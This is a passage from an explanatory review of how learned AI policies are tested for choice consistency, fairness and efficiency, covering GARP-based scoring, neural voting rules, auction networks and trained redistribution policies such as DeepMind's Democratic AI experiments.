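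Later studies also found uneven consistency. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, the models answered all five questions together by choosing one of 100 randomly drawn combinations of answers that satisfied that round's budget. Seven models were more consistent than 95 percent of simulated random choosers. About two would be expected to be by chance, so some of the models probably had fairly stable preferences. Most of the 39 were not clearly more consistent than random choosers, but the 100 combinations may have left out the answers a consistent model would have picked. All seven models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

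Andrews (2026) reviews further evidence in *Revealed Rationality*. Wen (2025) found that giving a model a persona, such as "economist", made it violate GARP considerably more. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the axioms of expected utility, which govern choices between gambles, and found widespread violations but clear improvement in models that reasoned longer.

### Scoring AI systems without labels

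Andrews proposes making these tests a routine part of evaluating and training AI systems. Unlike most evaluations, they don't need outside labels such as correct answers or human ratings. They need only the system's choices from a set of budgets, which a computer can generate. The evaluator computes the CCEI and either reports 1 − CCEI as a penalty or trains the system to reduce it. Because GARP is necessary and sufficient for utility maximization, a system that satisfies it cannot fail any other test of utility maximization on the same choices.

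Two details of Andrews's proposal address weaknesses described above. If the evaluator draws prices at random from a continuous range and the system always spends its full budget, exact ties almost never occur, so a CCEI of 1 means that GARP holds. Andrews also suggests describing the same problem in several ways and putting all the answers in one batch. This penalizes a system that is consistent within each wording but changes its choices between wordings. Chen and colleagues instead scored each wording separately. The system should keep one role throughout a batch, because an economist and a charity worker may reasonably choose differently.

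The paper applies the same approach to beliefs. A system's probability estimates are coherent if no set of bets, at odds based on those estimates, guarantees the system a loss. A third test checks whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function could together explain choices between uncertain payoffs.

No experiments have tested the proposal yet. Aguiar and Kashaev worry that adding such a penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways, and they cite evidence from Nitsch and colleagues (2022) that the CCEI is very sensitive to experimental design. They prefer to train models on artificial choices that already satisfy GARP.

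Andrews states that consistency is not enough, because the preference behind consistent choices could be terrible. For example, in the experiments on giving, all eight Berkeley students who satisfied GARP always kept everything for themselves. Keeping everything is always consistent, and it is easy to do 50 times in a row. The students who shared had to balance two payoffs at constantly changing prices, which gave them many more chances to choose inconsistently.

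The opening example shows that a chooser can be impartial and efficient but inconsistent. Swapping the two players turns the first problem into the second and also turns (2, 5) into (5, 2), so she treats the players exactly alike, as anonymity requires. She also wastes nothing. A penalty based on the CCEI would push a policy away from her behaviour, but not from that of the selfish students, who are efficient and consistent but as partial as possible.

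### What straight budgets cannot reveal

For anyone interested in Pareto efficiency, the test has a more serious limit. Consider a chooser who follows the Fehr-Schmidt equation with an envy weight of 1 and a guilt weight of 0.8. With 12 tokens, she takes (4, 4) at prices (1, 2) and again at prices (2, 1). These choices satisfy GARP, and Afriat's construction can explain them with a utility function that increases in both payoffs:

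U = the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y

At either set of prices, one of these two sums is the amount spent, so U cannot exceed 12, and (4, 4) reaches 12. But U, which is increasing, does not match her real preference about waste. She gives (4, 4) a score of 4 and (4, 10) a score of −2, so she would destroy $6 of the other player's money if she could. U scores the same outcomes at 12 and 18, which ranks (4, 10) higher.

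Testing more budgets of the same kind would not reveal that a chooser violates efficiency. As long as she spends everything, one player can gain only at the other's expense, as in an ordinary dictator game. If her choices are perfectly consistent, Afriat's theorem guarantees that an increasing utility function explains them, however many she makes. A perfect consistency score is therefore not evidence that the policy respects efficiency, since a chooser who violates it can get the same score.

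Letting people leave tokens unspent helps only a little. The Berkeley students could do this, but 64 of the 76 never left a meaningful amount. Researchers have to count unspent tokens separately, because the usual calculation treats whatever a person spent as her income. If she took (3, 3) and left 3 of her 12 tokens unspent, her choice would look like an ordinary one from a budget of 9. Envy would still go undetected, since an envious person can spend the tokens on herself.

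A test can reveal a taste for destruction only if its choice sets let both players gain together or let one gain without the other losing. The step-shaped regions in the experiment on Pareto-damaging choices do this. So do upward-sloping budgets, such as those in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, where choosers could only lower the value of both players' tokens. When the chooser had 10 tokens and the other player had 130, the full value of 10 cents a token paid the chooser $1 and the other player $13. Lowering the value to 5 cents paid them 50 cents and $6.50.

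Eight of the 34 students in the fifth session lowered the value at least once. All 34 had a CCEI of 1 on the ordinary budgets, so the index could not distinguish the students who would pay to make someone else poorer. Andreoni and Miller then applied a modified consistency test to both sets of choices together, and four of the eight passed.

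## How can a learned rule be tested for fairness and efficiency?

Consistent choices can still waste money or favour one person over another, so researchers must test for efficiency and fairness directly. Hornischer and Terzopoulou developed a method for testing learned voting rules, and it also applies to rules that divide money.

### Scoring a rule case by case

One method tests a learned rule on profiles, each of which lists how every voter ranks the options. For a given axiom, a profile scores 1 if the rule satisfies the axiom there, −1 if the rule violates it and 0 if the axiom doesn't apply. The rule's satisfaction degree is the share of applicable profiles that score 1.

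The Pareto principle, for example, applies only when every voter ranks one option above another, and the rule passes if the lower-ranked option does not win. Suppose 40 of 1,000 profiles contain such a unanimous preference, and the rule elects the lower-ranked option in 10 of them. Its satisfaction degree is 30/40, or 75 percent. Counting the other 960 profiles as passes would raise the score to 99 percent.

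Anonymity and neutrality apply to every profile. The Condorcet principle applies when one option beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, and requires the rule to elect that option alone. Independence requires that if *x* wins and *y* loses, *y* must still lose however the voters rearrange the other options, as long as every voter keeps the same order between *x* and *y*.

We can check the Pareto and Condorcet principles from a profile and its winner. For the other three, we have to alter the profile and run the rule again, and there are too many possible alterations to try them all. Fifty-five voters, for example, can stand in about 10⁷³ orders. Hornischer and Terzopoulou therefore try 50 random reorderings per profile, as in their neutrality test. The measured failure rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If 1 percent of each profile's reorderings change a network's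 winner, the network will fail on about 40 percent of profiles with 50 tries each, but on 1 percent with a single try.

### What the voting networks learned

Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained three types of network: an ordinary feedforward network, a convolutional network and an averaging network. The convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, processes the profile as a grid. The averaging network converts each ballot into a list of numbers and averages the lists.

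Each network saw three million simulated elections with up to 77 voters and 7 options, along with the winners under plurality, Borda or Copeland. (Copeland elects the option that beats the most others head to head.) The researchers generated ballots in four ways:

- **Impartial culture**: every ranking is equally likely.
- **Mallows**: the rankings cluster around a reference ranking.
- **Euclidean**: voters and options are random points on a plane, and voters prefer nearby options.
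- **Urn**: each ranking that a voter draws becomes more likely for later voters.

They then tested each axiom on 400 applicable profiles, generated in the same way as the training elections. All three types of network often failed neutrality, but no network violated the Pareto principle. Some satisfied the Condorcet principle more often than the rule they were trained to imitate. In one case, the network elected the Condorcet winner in 79.75 percent of applicable profiles, compared with 73.25 percent for the rule.

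Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested whether training a network on examples of an axiom helps it satisfy that axiom. They copied elections from the training data, with the options renamed or the voters reordered, and trained networks further on the copies. This could improve a network, but it did not reliably improve neutrality or anonymity more than training on the same number of fresh elections. For the convolutional and averaging networks, training on renamed copies nearly always produced worse neutrality than training on fresh elections. One likely reason is that random ballots already put every option in every position, so the copies add little. Renamed copies did reduce the amount of fresh data some networks needed, since these networks stayed about as accurate when only 10 percent of their training elections were fresh and the rest were renamed copies.

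In the last experiment, the researchers trained the networks on the axioms themselves, without any example winners, by turning each axiom into a penalty. The Pareto penalty, for instance, adds up the probabilities that the network gives to options that every voter ranks below some other option. The researchers also added a penalty for naming no winner, which would satisfy some axioms trivially. Perfect scores were impossible because Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that no voting rule can always satisfy anonymity, the Pareto principle and independence together.

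The table gives satisfaction degrees, in percent, for impartial-culture elections with up to 5 options. Stable Voting, a recently proposed rule, had the highest average of the 16 known rules compared.

| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Pareto | Independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 39.5 | 77.1 |
| Averaging network | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 100 | 41.8 | 81.7 |
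| Averaging network, all relabellings | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 | 87.6 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 100 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 | 88.6 |

The feedforward network failed anonymity in more than a fifth of profiles, even though its training penalized such failures. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting rules, notes that scores on axioms can diverge sharply from the training objective. The averaging network became neutral only when the researchers ran it on every relabelling of the options, converted the outputs back to the original labels and averaged them.

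Stable Voting leads that network by one point here, but when Hornischer and Terzopoulou averaged five repetitions of the test, the network led by 88.5 to 88.1. With 400 profiles, an independence score near 40 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is enough to shift the average of the five axioms by 1. We therefore can't determine from this test which of the two is better. They are still different rules, because the network chose a different set of winners from each of its closest known rivals in at least about 9 percent of elections.

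### A protocol for dividing money

The same method works for the investment game, where a redistribution mechanism divides a common fund. A case is now the four players' endowments and contributions in one round, and the rule outputs their four payouts.

| Property | Test | The rule passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Swap two players' endowments and contributions | Their payouts swap and the others stay the same |
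| Monotonicity | Raise one player's contribution by a coin | That player's payout does not fall |
| Full payout | Add up the payouts | They equal 1.6 times the contributions |
| Weak efficiency | Search for another feasible division | None is better for everyone |

To test anonymity, the tester has to swap players' endowments along with their contributions. Swapping only the contributions would test a different property, whether the rule ignores endowments. A rule that pays players according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute is anonymous but would fail that test. Four players can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the tester can try them all.

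Monotonicity applies whenever the player has a coin left to contribute, and the tester must decide whether it concerns her payout or her share of the fund. Suppose the other three players contribute 20 coins in total and she raises her contribution from 5 to 6, so the fund grows from 40 to 41.6. If her share falls from 25 to 24.5 percent, her payout still rises from 10 to 10.19, and the rule passes the payout version of the test. If her share falls to 24 percent, her payout falls to 9.98, and the rule fails. A rule can pass even if each extra coin returns less than one coin to the contributor, as happens with equal shares.

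When a rule divides money, checking that it pays out the whole fund replaces the search for a better allocation. If money is left over, sharing it out would make everyone better off. If none is left, nobody can gain unless someone else loses, so the division is also strictly efficient. The search matters more for indivisible goods. With two people and three goods, there are 27 possible allocations, including those that leave goods unassigned, and a computer can compare them all. The number triples with each additional good, so larger problems need an optimization program.

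A tester may be able to check every possible case instead of sampling. The redistribution policy of Koster and colleagues has no memory, and players contribute whole coins. If all four players have ten coins, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 possible cases. The five sets of endowments in their main experiments give 28,105 cases, and all endowments from 1 to 10 coins give about 18 million, which is still manageable. A policy that remembers earlier rounds is much harder to test, because each case must include the history. If four players have ten coins each in every round, there are more than 10⁴¹ possible histories of ten rounds.

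Network outputs are rounded, so the tester should allow a small tolerance. The tester should also record the size of each violation, because a player who loses five coins by contributing more has a much stronger complaint than one who loses a hundredth of a coin.

### Outcomes after players adapt

All four tests hold contributions fixed, but real players change their contributions in response to the rule. Equal shares pass every test in every case. If nobody contributes, the fund is empty and the payouts correctly add up to zero, even though four players with equal endowments would all have earned more by contributing everything.

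In Koster and colleagues' experiments, contributions fell over time under equal shares and rose when each player received 1.6 times her own contribution. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reports that equal division also undermined cooperation in a game about a shared resource, while division in proportion to contributions initially increased it.

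To test adapted outcomes, we need a definition of efficiency that covers the whole game. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, provide one for policies that affect several people over many steps. They give each person *i* a value for policy π, which is the expected sum of her rewards over H steps:

Vᵢ(π) = E[rᵢ(step 1) + rᵢ(step 2) + … + rᵢ(step H)]

They argue that any acceptable measure of fairness must rank one policy above another if the first gives somebody a higher value and nobody a lower one. In the investment game, a tester could run many complete games under the policy and its rivals, average each role's total earnings, and look for a rival that improves on the policy. If contributions collapse under equal shares but stay high under another rule, and every player earns more under that other rule, it is an improvement on equal shares.

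The tests for the other properties change as well. To test monotonicity, the tester would make one player contribute an extra coin, let the others respond in later rounds, and compare that player's total payouts with and without the extra coin. To test anonymity, the tester would assign people to seats at random, so that differences between seats with equal endowments don't simply reflect who sat there.

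These results are less certain than those for a single round. The tester can compare the policy only with rival policies she thinks of, so finding no improvement doesn't prove that it is efficient. Fan and colleagues' objection to averages also applies, since a policy may favour a different player in each game. And if virtual players stand in for people, the result depends on how well the virtual players predict people's reactions to an unfamiliar rule. Koster and colleagues note that their virtual players had to respond to payouts that might lie outside the human data.

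### What a sample without violations shows

If a rule violates an axiom in a fraction v of applicable cases, the chance of finding no violation in n independent cases is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound on v of about 3/n. The voting networks' perfect Pareto scores on 400 profiles therefore rule out violation rates above roughly 0.75 percent at 95 percent confidence.

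Only cases to which the axiom applies count towards n. If a tester draws 10,000 profiles and the axiom applies to 1 percent of them, about 100 cases count and the bound is near 3 percent. She can draw more profiles. She can also construct cases in which the axiom applies, but the bound then describes the constructed cases, not the original ones.

The bound also assumes that the developer fixed the rule before the test. A network that violates an axiom in 1 percent of cases has a 37 percent chance of passing a test with 100 cases. If a developer trains five such networks, the chance that at least one passes is 90 percent. Anyone who keeps retraining until a network passes therefore needs fresh cases for the final test.

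### Search, structure and verification

Testing random cases is a poor way to find rare violations. If a rule fails in just one of the 14,641 cases above, a random sample of 1,000 has a 7 percent chance of including it. A program that deliberately searches for failures can do much better, but it can also miss them.

In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) studied neural networks that run auctions and should be strategyproof, meaning that no bidder can gain by lying about what the items are worth to her. The usual test starts from the truthful bid and adjusts it step by step to increase the bidder's gain. To measure how much this search misses, Curry and colleagues also computed the largest possible gain. They could do this because their networks are built from linear pieces, so an optimization program can represent them exactly and find the best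 lie.

In most settings, the stepwise search found an average gain only about 60 to 80 percent as large as the true average, even with 1,000 steps. For one auction with two bidders and two items, the search found an average gain of 0.006, while the exact method found 0.011. A search that finds no counterexample is therefore weak evidence that a rule satisfies an axiom, although finding one proves that the rule violates it.

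The exact method covers every lie a bidder could tell, but only for one set of true valuations at a time. Curry and colleagues ran it on 1,000 random sets, so their averages still depend on sampling. The method can also be slow. With two bidders, each calculation averaged between 2 and 18 seconds for two items and about 160 seconds for three.

Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, verified a property for all possible inputs at once. Their networks choose the winner of a single-item auction, and the property is monotonicity: a winning bidder who raises her bid must still win. This closely resembles the contribution test for redistribution policies. The method has up to three stages:

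1. **Verification.** For each bidder, an optimization program searches all possible bids for the largest increase that would turn her win into a loss. If no such increase exists for any bidder, the network is monotonic everywhere.
2. **Retraining.** If the program finds a counterexample, the researchers add a penalty for it and train the network further.
3. **Repair.** If violations remain, another program runs during the auction. It finds the highest bid at which the apparent winner would lose, given the others' bids, and she wins only if she bids more than that.

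For most of the researchers' 65 bid distributions, training once or a few times was enough to get close to the highest possible revenue. Two distributions, which they designed to be difficult, required retraining and repair. The main limitation is the small scale of the tests, which used networks with two hidden layers of 20 units each and auctions with at most five bidders.

Guo and colleagues also suggest checking other rules by training a small network to imitate them and verifying the network. However, a proof about the network does not guarantee that the original rule has the same property. In their own results, the imitated rule was usually not monotonic, but the small networks often were, because they were too simple to copy its irregularities.

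Some properties follow from a network's structure, so testers don't need to search for violations. Koster and colleagues used a network that applies the same calculations to every player, so reordering the players only reorders the payouts in the same way. Its last step, called a softmax, converts the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. The policy therefore satisfies anonymity and full payout whatever it learns. A few test cases are still worthwhile, because a programming error could break either guarantee. The structure does not guarantee monotonicity, but there are so few possible cases that a tester can check them all.

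### How the choice of cases changes the score

Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, tested rules for electing committees on 25,000 profiles for each combination of committee size, number of candidates and type of electorate. When voters ranked candidates at random, even the worst possible committees violated few axioms, since no candidate had a much better claim than another. When voters largely agreed, most rules had more violations. Small differences in how the researchers generated ballots also mattered. They used two standard methods for creating voters who rank candidates by closeness to a favourite on a line. Many rules often violated an axiom called local stability with one method, but there were no violations with the other. (Local stability requires that no sufficiently large group of voters all prefer the same outsider to every committee member.)

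Caiata and colleagues report violations as a share of all profiles, including those where the axiom doesn't apply, which can make a bad rule look good. Under one of their axioms, if all voters have the same favourites and those candidates would exactly fill the committee, all of them must be elected. Picking committees at random violated this axiom in only 7.1 percent of cases, mainly because voters rarely agree so completely. The satisfaction degree avoids this problem, but it can hide which cases the axiom applies to. Unanimous preferences are so unlikely in large impartial-culture elections that almost all the profiles that tested the Pareto principle would have had fewer than ten voters.

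Candidate labels can also distort a score. In one test electorate, all voters have the same ranking, and the generator always lists the candidates in the same order. A rule that ignored the ballots and elected the first candidate on the list would get a perfect score. Caiata and colleagues therefore rename the candidates at random in every profile.

Checking every case in the investment game avoids sampling error, but it gives common and very rare situations equal weight. Suppose a rule violates monotonicity only when at least three of the four players contribute nothing. With ten coins each, that is 41 of the 14,641 cases, or 0.3 percent. If contributions collapse under this rule, those cases could make up most of the rounds people play. A tester should therefore also report the violation rate in real games played under the rule she is testing, because people may contribute very differently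 under another rule.

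## What do redistribution policies trained on human play do?

Researchers have tested very few trained redistribution policies on real people. The best-documented example is the investment-game policy that Koster, Balaguer and colleagues describe in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). They trained the policy to win votes, then had thousands of people play under it and vote on it.

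### The elections

Each group of four had one randomly chosen "head" player, who received 10 coins every round, and three "tail" players, who each received the same amount: 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group. The group played ten practice rounds with equal shares, then ten rounds under each of two rival rules. Players knew the rules only as "referee A" and "referee B" and had to learn from experience how each one paid out. They then voted for a rule, and a lottery picked the one used for four more paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being picked equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

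The policy's main rivals were three hand-written rules, based on the same principles of fairness that divided the Norwegian business students. Suppose the head contributes 5 of her 10 coins, and each tail player contributes all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Payment | Head | Each tail player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
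| Libertarian | 1.6 times the player's own contribution | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of the endowment contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

In a first experiment with 756 people, tail players quickly learned to contribute under the liberal egalitarian rule, but head players' contributions stayed flat, perhaps because contributing could leave them worse off. If all four players in the example contribute everything, each receives 8.8 coins, but the head player could have finished the round with at least 10 by contributing nothing.

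### Virtual players and virtual votes

Training the policy took about ten million games, far too many to play with people, so Koster and colleagues used virtual players instead. Each virtual player is a neural network with a memory. After every round, it receives everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts and outputs a probability for each number of coins it could contribute next. The researchers trained these networks on games played by about 4,000 pilot participants, some of whom had played under early versions of the AI policy, then checked the networks' predictions on 384 other people.

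A formula supplied the votes. The chance that a virtual player votes for rule A over rule B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 · (S_A − S_B)))

Here S_A is the player's payout under rule A divided by her endowment, summed over the ten rounds, and S_B is the same for rule B. If A pays her one endowment more than B in total, she votes for A with 80 percent probability. One endowment is two coins for a tail player and ten for the head player. The formula therefore strongly rewards the policy for paying players with small endowments, even before the policy has learned anything about how people contribute.

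Koster and colleagues chose this formula because relative payouts best predicted votes in the pilot games. The evidence from the main elections is more mixed. In their preprint's regressions, relative payouts helped to predict votes in the elections against all four rival rules they analysed, but the absolute payout had the larger test statistic in the elections against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules.

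In each of 10,000 training steps, the virtual players played 512 games under the current policy and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, then voted. The algorithm adjusted the policy to increase its expected votes. The researchers used the liberal egalitarian rule as the opponent because it had won a simulated tournament among the three hand-written rules and blends of them.

### What the policy learned

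The trained policy is broadly liberal egalitarian, since it pays players according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. But it is much harsher on low contributors than a standard liberal egalitarian policy, and gives almost nothing back to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment.

This penalty depends on what the other players do, because the policy always pays out the whole fund and can withhold money from a low contributor only by paying it to someone else. The policy also treats identical players identically, so if four players each have 10 coins and contribute one, each gets 1.6 coins back.

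Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, a review by many of the same researchers, add that the policy overcompensated players for contributing when groups had equal endowments. They suggest that this helped people discover sooner that contributing pays.

### How people voted

The table gives the votes for the policy against each rival. The last column shows how its share varied with the tail players' endowments.

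| Rival | Votes for the policy | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% | 56.8–70.7% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% | 57.5–66.7% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% | 43.5–64.5% |
| Policy trained on rational players | 421 of 736 | 57.2% | 47.9–66.7% |
| Human referees | – | 62.4% | one endowment only |

The preprint reports the same overall shares, except that it gives 63.3 percent for the human referees. Both versions appear to contain a small error in the liberal egalitarian result. The preprint's counts for the five endowment levels add up to 951 of 1,768 votes, or 53.8 percent, and the reported total of 4,776 participants fits only that count. At 53.8 percent, the policy still won, but by a smaller margin than reported.

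The policy won 64.5 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule when endowments were equal, but it did much worse in the most unequal groups. For those groups, the journal article reports 47.4 percent and no reliable difference between the rules. However, that figure combines two endowment levels. The policy won 51.8 percent when the tail players had 4 coins and 43.5 percent when they had 2. If the 372 votes in the 2-coin games were independent, a deficit that large would rarely occur by chance. But players in the same group voted on the same games, so the evidence is weaker than the number of votes suggests.

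The human referees were 61 former players who divided the fund and earned £2 for each vote they won. They had practised in three full games with virtual players. Unlike the policy, they could take earlier rounds into account. They responded less to contributions than the policy did, and they paid tail players too little for contributing generously from small endowments. The researchers slowed the policy to a human pace so that players would not favour it for its speed. The result shows that the policy can beat people who had about an hour of training, which is a modest standard.

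The contest with the policy trained on rational players tests whether the human data mattered. To train this policy, Koster and colleagues replaced the virtual players with artificial ones that knew the redistribution rule exactly. After each round, these players adjusted their contributions in whichever direction would have earned them more if nobody else had changed theirs. Everything else stayed the same, including the formula for votes.

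When endowments were unequal, the resulting policy paid mostly the tail players, who hold three of the four votes. But when people played under it, the head player quickly stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. With equal endowments, the two policies did about equally well. Imitating people therefore worked better than one particular model of rational players when endowments were unequal, but a better model might have closed the gap.

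Tacchetti and colleagues describe a similar problem with the AI Economist, a planner that learned to set taxes in a simulated economy without human data. It taxed every income level at more than 50 percent and some low earners at up to 80 percent. An early version of the AI Economist study included trials with people, but the results were inconclusive.

### Which properties the policy has

The network's structure guarantees anonymity and full payout, as explained above, so neither depends on the experiments. An anonymous policy can still pay two players differently for the same contribution if their endowments differ.

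Paying out the whole fund makes each round's division efficient, but efficiency over the whole game also depends on how much people contribute. The policy produced a higher group surplus than the one trained on rational players. Koster and colleagues report a favourable balance between surplus and equality, but they don't claim that the policy maximizes the surplus. Under the libertarian rule, by contrast, contributing everything is always the most profitable choice, although people may take time to learn this.

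The reports also leave open whether another rule would have made all four players better off. Koster and colleagues have published their data, so this would be easy to check for the rules they tested.

The policy redistributes money from the player with the largest endowment to the others, which reduces the initial inequality. It does not equalize payouts, and it creates a large gap in payouts between two players with the same endowment if one contributes much less.

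Monotonicity, which requires that contributing more never lowers a player's payout, is untested. The published plots show a strong incentive to contribute, but they average over the three tail players, and averaging could hide exceptions.

The elections are good evidence that people preferred the policy to several specific rivals. The percentages are shares of individual votes across all groups, so a high percentage does not mean that the policy won a majority in most groups. A policy that won all four votes in half of the groups and one vote in each of the others would have 62.5 percent of the votes but a majority in only half of the groups. The training also maximized votes, not the number of groups won.

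Several head-to-head wins do not show that the policy would beat every alternative. It probably lost to the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal groups, and nobody has tested it against most other possible rules. Majority preferences can also form cycles, so a rule that beats five rivals may lose to a sixth. Cycles are a particular risk when people divide money, because once the contributions are in, any division that gives a player something can lose a vote to one that takes her money and shares it among the other three.

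The researchers found no cycles in their simulated tournament. But virtual players cast the votes, and the tournament covered only blends of hand-written rules, none of which had a cut-off for low contributors.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Saetra et al. (2022) object to the name "Democratic AI" and describe the method as "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". That is a fair description of the elections, in which people compared two unexplained rules after ten rounds of each.

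### A pool that can run out

In the investment game, players receive new endowments every round, so a bad round does no lasting damage. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a game in which the group can exhaust its resources. They also trained their policy, a "social planner", to maximize players' total earnings instead of votes.

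The game starts with a pool of 200 units. Each round, the planner gives some or all of the pool to four players, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40 percent, but the pool can never exceed 200, and if it reaches zero it cannot recover. The group can keep about 29 percent of what it receives without shrinking the pool, because the other 71 percent grows back to the original amount. From a full pool, that is about 14 units per player each round, and anyone who keeps more gains at the group's expense.

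The researchers again trained virtual players on human games and trained the planner on the virtual players. They compared the planner with three simple rules, using 40 new groups of people for each. The equal rule gives everyone a quarter of the pool, the proportional rule divides the pool according to what each player returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule averages the two. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 0.75 when one of four players earns everything.

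| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | With all four players active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

It is unclear from the wording how often the planner kept all four players active. Koster and colleagues write that 55 percent "of these" lasting games kept everyone active, which would be about 36 percent of all games. But 55 percent gives a whole number of games only if it is a share of all 40.

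Groups under the planner earned about 150 percent more than those under the proportional rule, the best of the three simple rules, and their earnings were more equal. Inequality was even lower under the equal and mixed rules, but mainly because everyone earned little. The researchers had not trained the planner to reduce inequality, but among its games that lasted to the end, those with higher total earnings tended to have less inequality. Under the proportional rule, inequality tended to rise with earnings.

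The preprint abstract of *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) says that players made "roughly equal gains". This overstates the result, since a Gini coefficient of 0.2 could mean that three players earned 100 units each and the fourth earned 15. The published abstract says only that the surplus was more equal.

How the planner treated players who returned nothing was crucial. The proportional rule excludes such players for good, since someone who receives nothing has nothing to return. The planner usually excluded them for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when it was large and favored reliable contributors when it was small.

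### The simpler rule that people preferred

From these patterns, Koster and colleagues wrote a simpler rule that blends the equal and proportional rules. If the pool contains R units, the equal rule gets the weight

w = (R / 200)²²

and the proportional rule gets the rest. The researchers chose the exponent of 22 because it produced the highest earnings with virtual players. With a full pool, w is 1 and everyone receives 50 units. At 190 units, w falls to 0.32, and a player who returned nothing in the previous round receives about 15. At 150 units, she receives less than a tenth of a unit. She is then effectively excluded, because players can only return whole units. The others can readmit her by rebuilding the pool.

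In a new experiment with people, this simpler rule produced similar total earnings to the planner and less inequality. The researchers then trained a second planner on a larger set of human games and compared it with the simpler rule, with 80 groups for each. The new planner produced higher total earnings, but the simpler rule again produced less inequality. People rated the simpler rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

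The policy with the highest total earnings was therefore not the one people liked most. But the ratings do not isolate the effect of the rules. Players under the simpler rule were told how it worked, while players under the planner were told only that it aimed to maximize everyone's earnings. Each group also rated only one rule, whereas voters in the investment game compared two directly.

The planner's network guarantees anonymity, as in the investment game. Because this planner has a memory, anonymity means that if players swapped their entire histories, they would also swap their payments. The full payout requirement does not apply, since leaving units in the pool can be the best way to preserve the pool.

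### Pools in a network

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* uses 50 simulated players that were not fitted to human data. The players form a network, and each one shares a pool with its neighbours and also belongs to its neighbours' pools. At each step, a player picks a neighbour at random and may copy that neighbour's choice to contribute or not. The probability of copying is 50 percent if both earned the same and 88 percent if the neighbour earned 2 units more. A player whose resources fall too low cannot contribute.

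A planner trained to increase average resources did well on the kinds of network it had trained on. In networks where a few players have many neighbours, nearly everyone was contributing after 200 steps under this planner, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. Under proportional division, about half of the players contributed and the Gini coefficient was about 0.65.

The planner performed worse on newly generated networks and in runs of 20,000 steps. In two of the four network types, contributions and resources rose and then declined, while inequality increased sharply. A simpler rule derived from the planner continued to perform well on all four types. It mixes equal and proportional division with payments to the pool's central player, in proportions that depend on how many neighbours that player has and how rich the neighbourhood is.

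This simpler rule resembles the one from the human experiments, because both make the division depend on available resources. The resemblance is not independent confirmation, because the planner began training by imitating several hand-written rules, including a version of the one Koster's team had designed. Seven of eight training runs succeeded when that version was included, and none of eight succeeded when the planner imitated only the equal and proportional rules.

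### When a policy exploits its virtual players

Any policy trained on virtual players can learn to exploit their errors. Suppose a designer uses virtual players to compare 100 policies that would each win exactly half of the votes among real people. If the predicted vote shares have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the policy with the highest prediction will appear to win about 57.5 percent, because it has the largest error in its favor. Searching through more policies increases this overestimate, and reinforcement learning is a very thorough search of this kind.

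The vote formula in the investment game counts what a player receives from the fund but not the coins she keeps. Suppose the head contributes all 10 coins every round under one rule and gets 8.8 back, but keeps all 10 under the other and receives nothing from the fund. She earns more under the second rule, yet the formula makes her almost certain to vote for the first. A policy could exploit this to win virtual votes by getting players to contribute at a loss.

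The virtual players' contributions can also be wrong, especially under policies unlike those in their training data. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that models trained by imitation may miss sudden shifts in a group's behaviour, such as when a habit spreads to everyone else once enough people adopt it. They also note that training a good policy requires accurate virtual players, but training those players requires data on how people behave under a good policy.

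One solution is to repeat the process. In HCMD-zero, researchers start with a random policy, collect human votes on it, train new virtual players and use them to improve the policy. After about seven cycles, the policy was more popular than strong hand-written rules. Koster's team also added data from new human games during development in both of their projects.

The choice of virtual players can also introduce bias. In the common-pool study, Koster and colleagues selected four networks as virtual players that produced high earnings under the hand-written rules and low earnings under a random one. These networks may have been more cooperative than typical people. But in the later experiments, real groups' earnings, inequality and survival closely matched the predictions.

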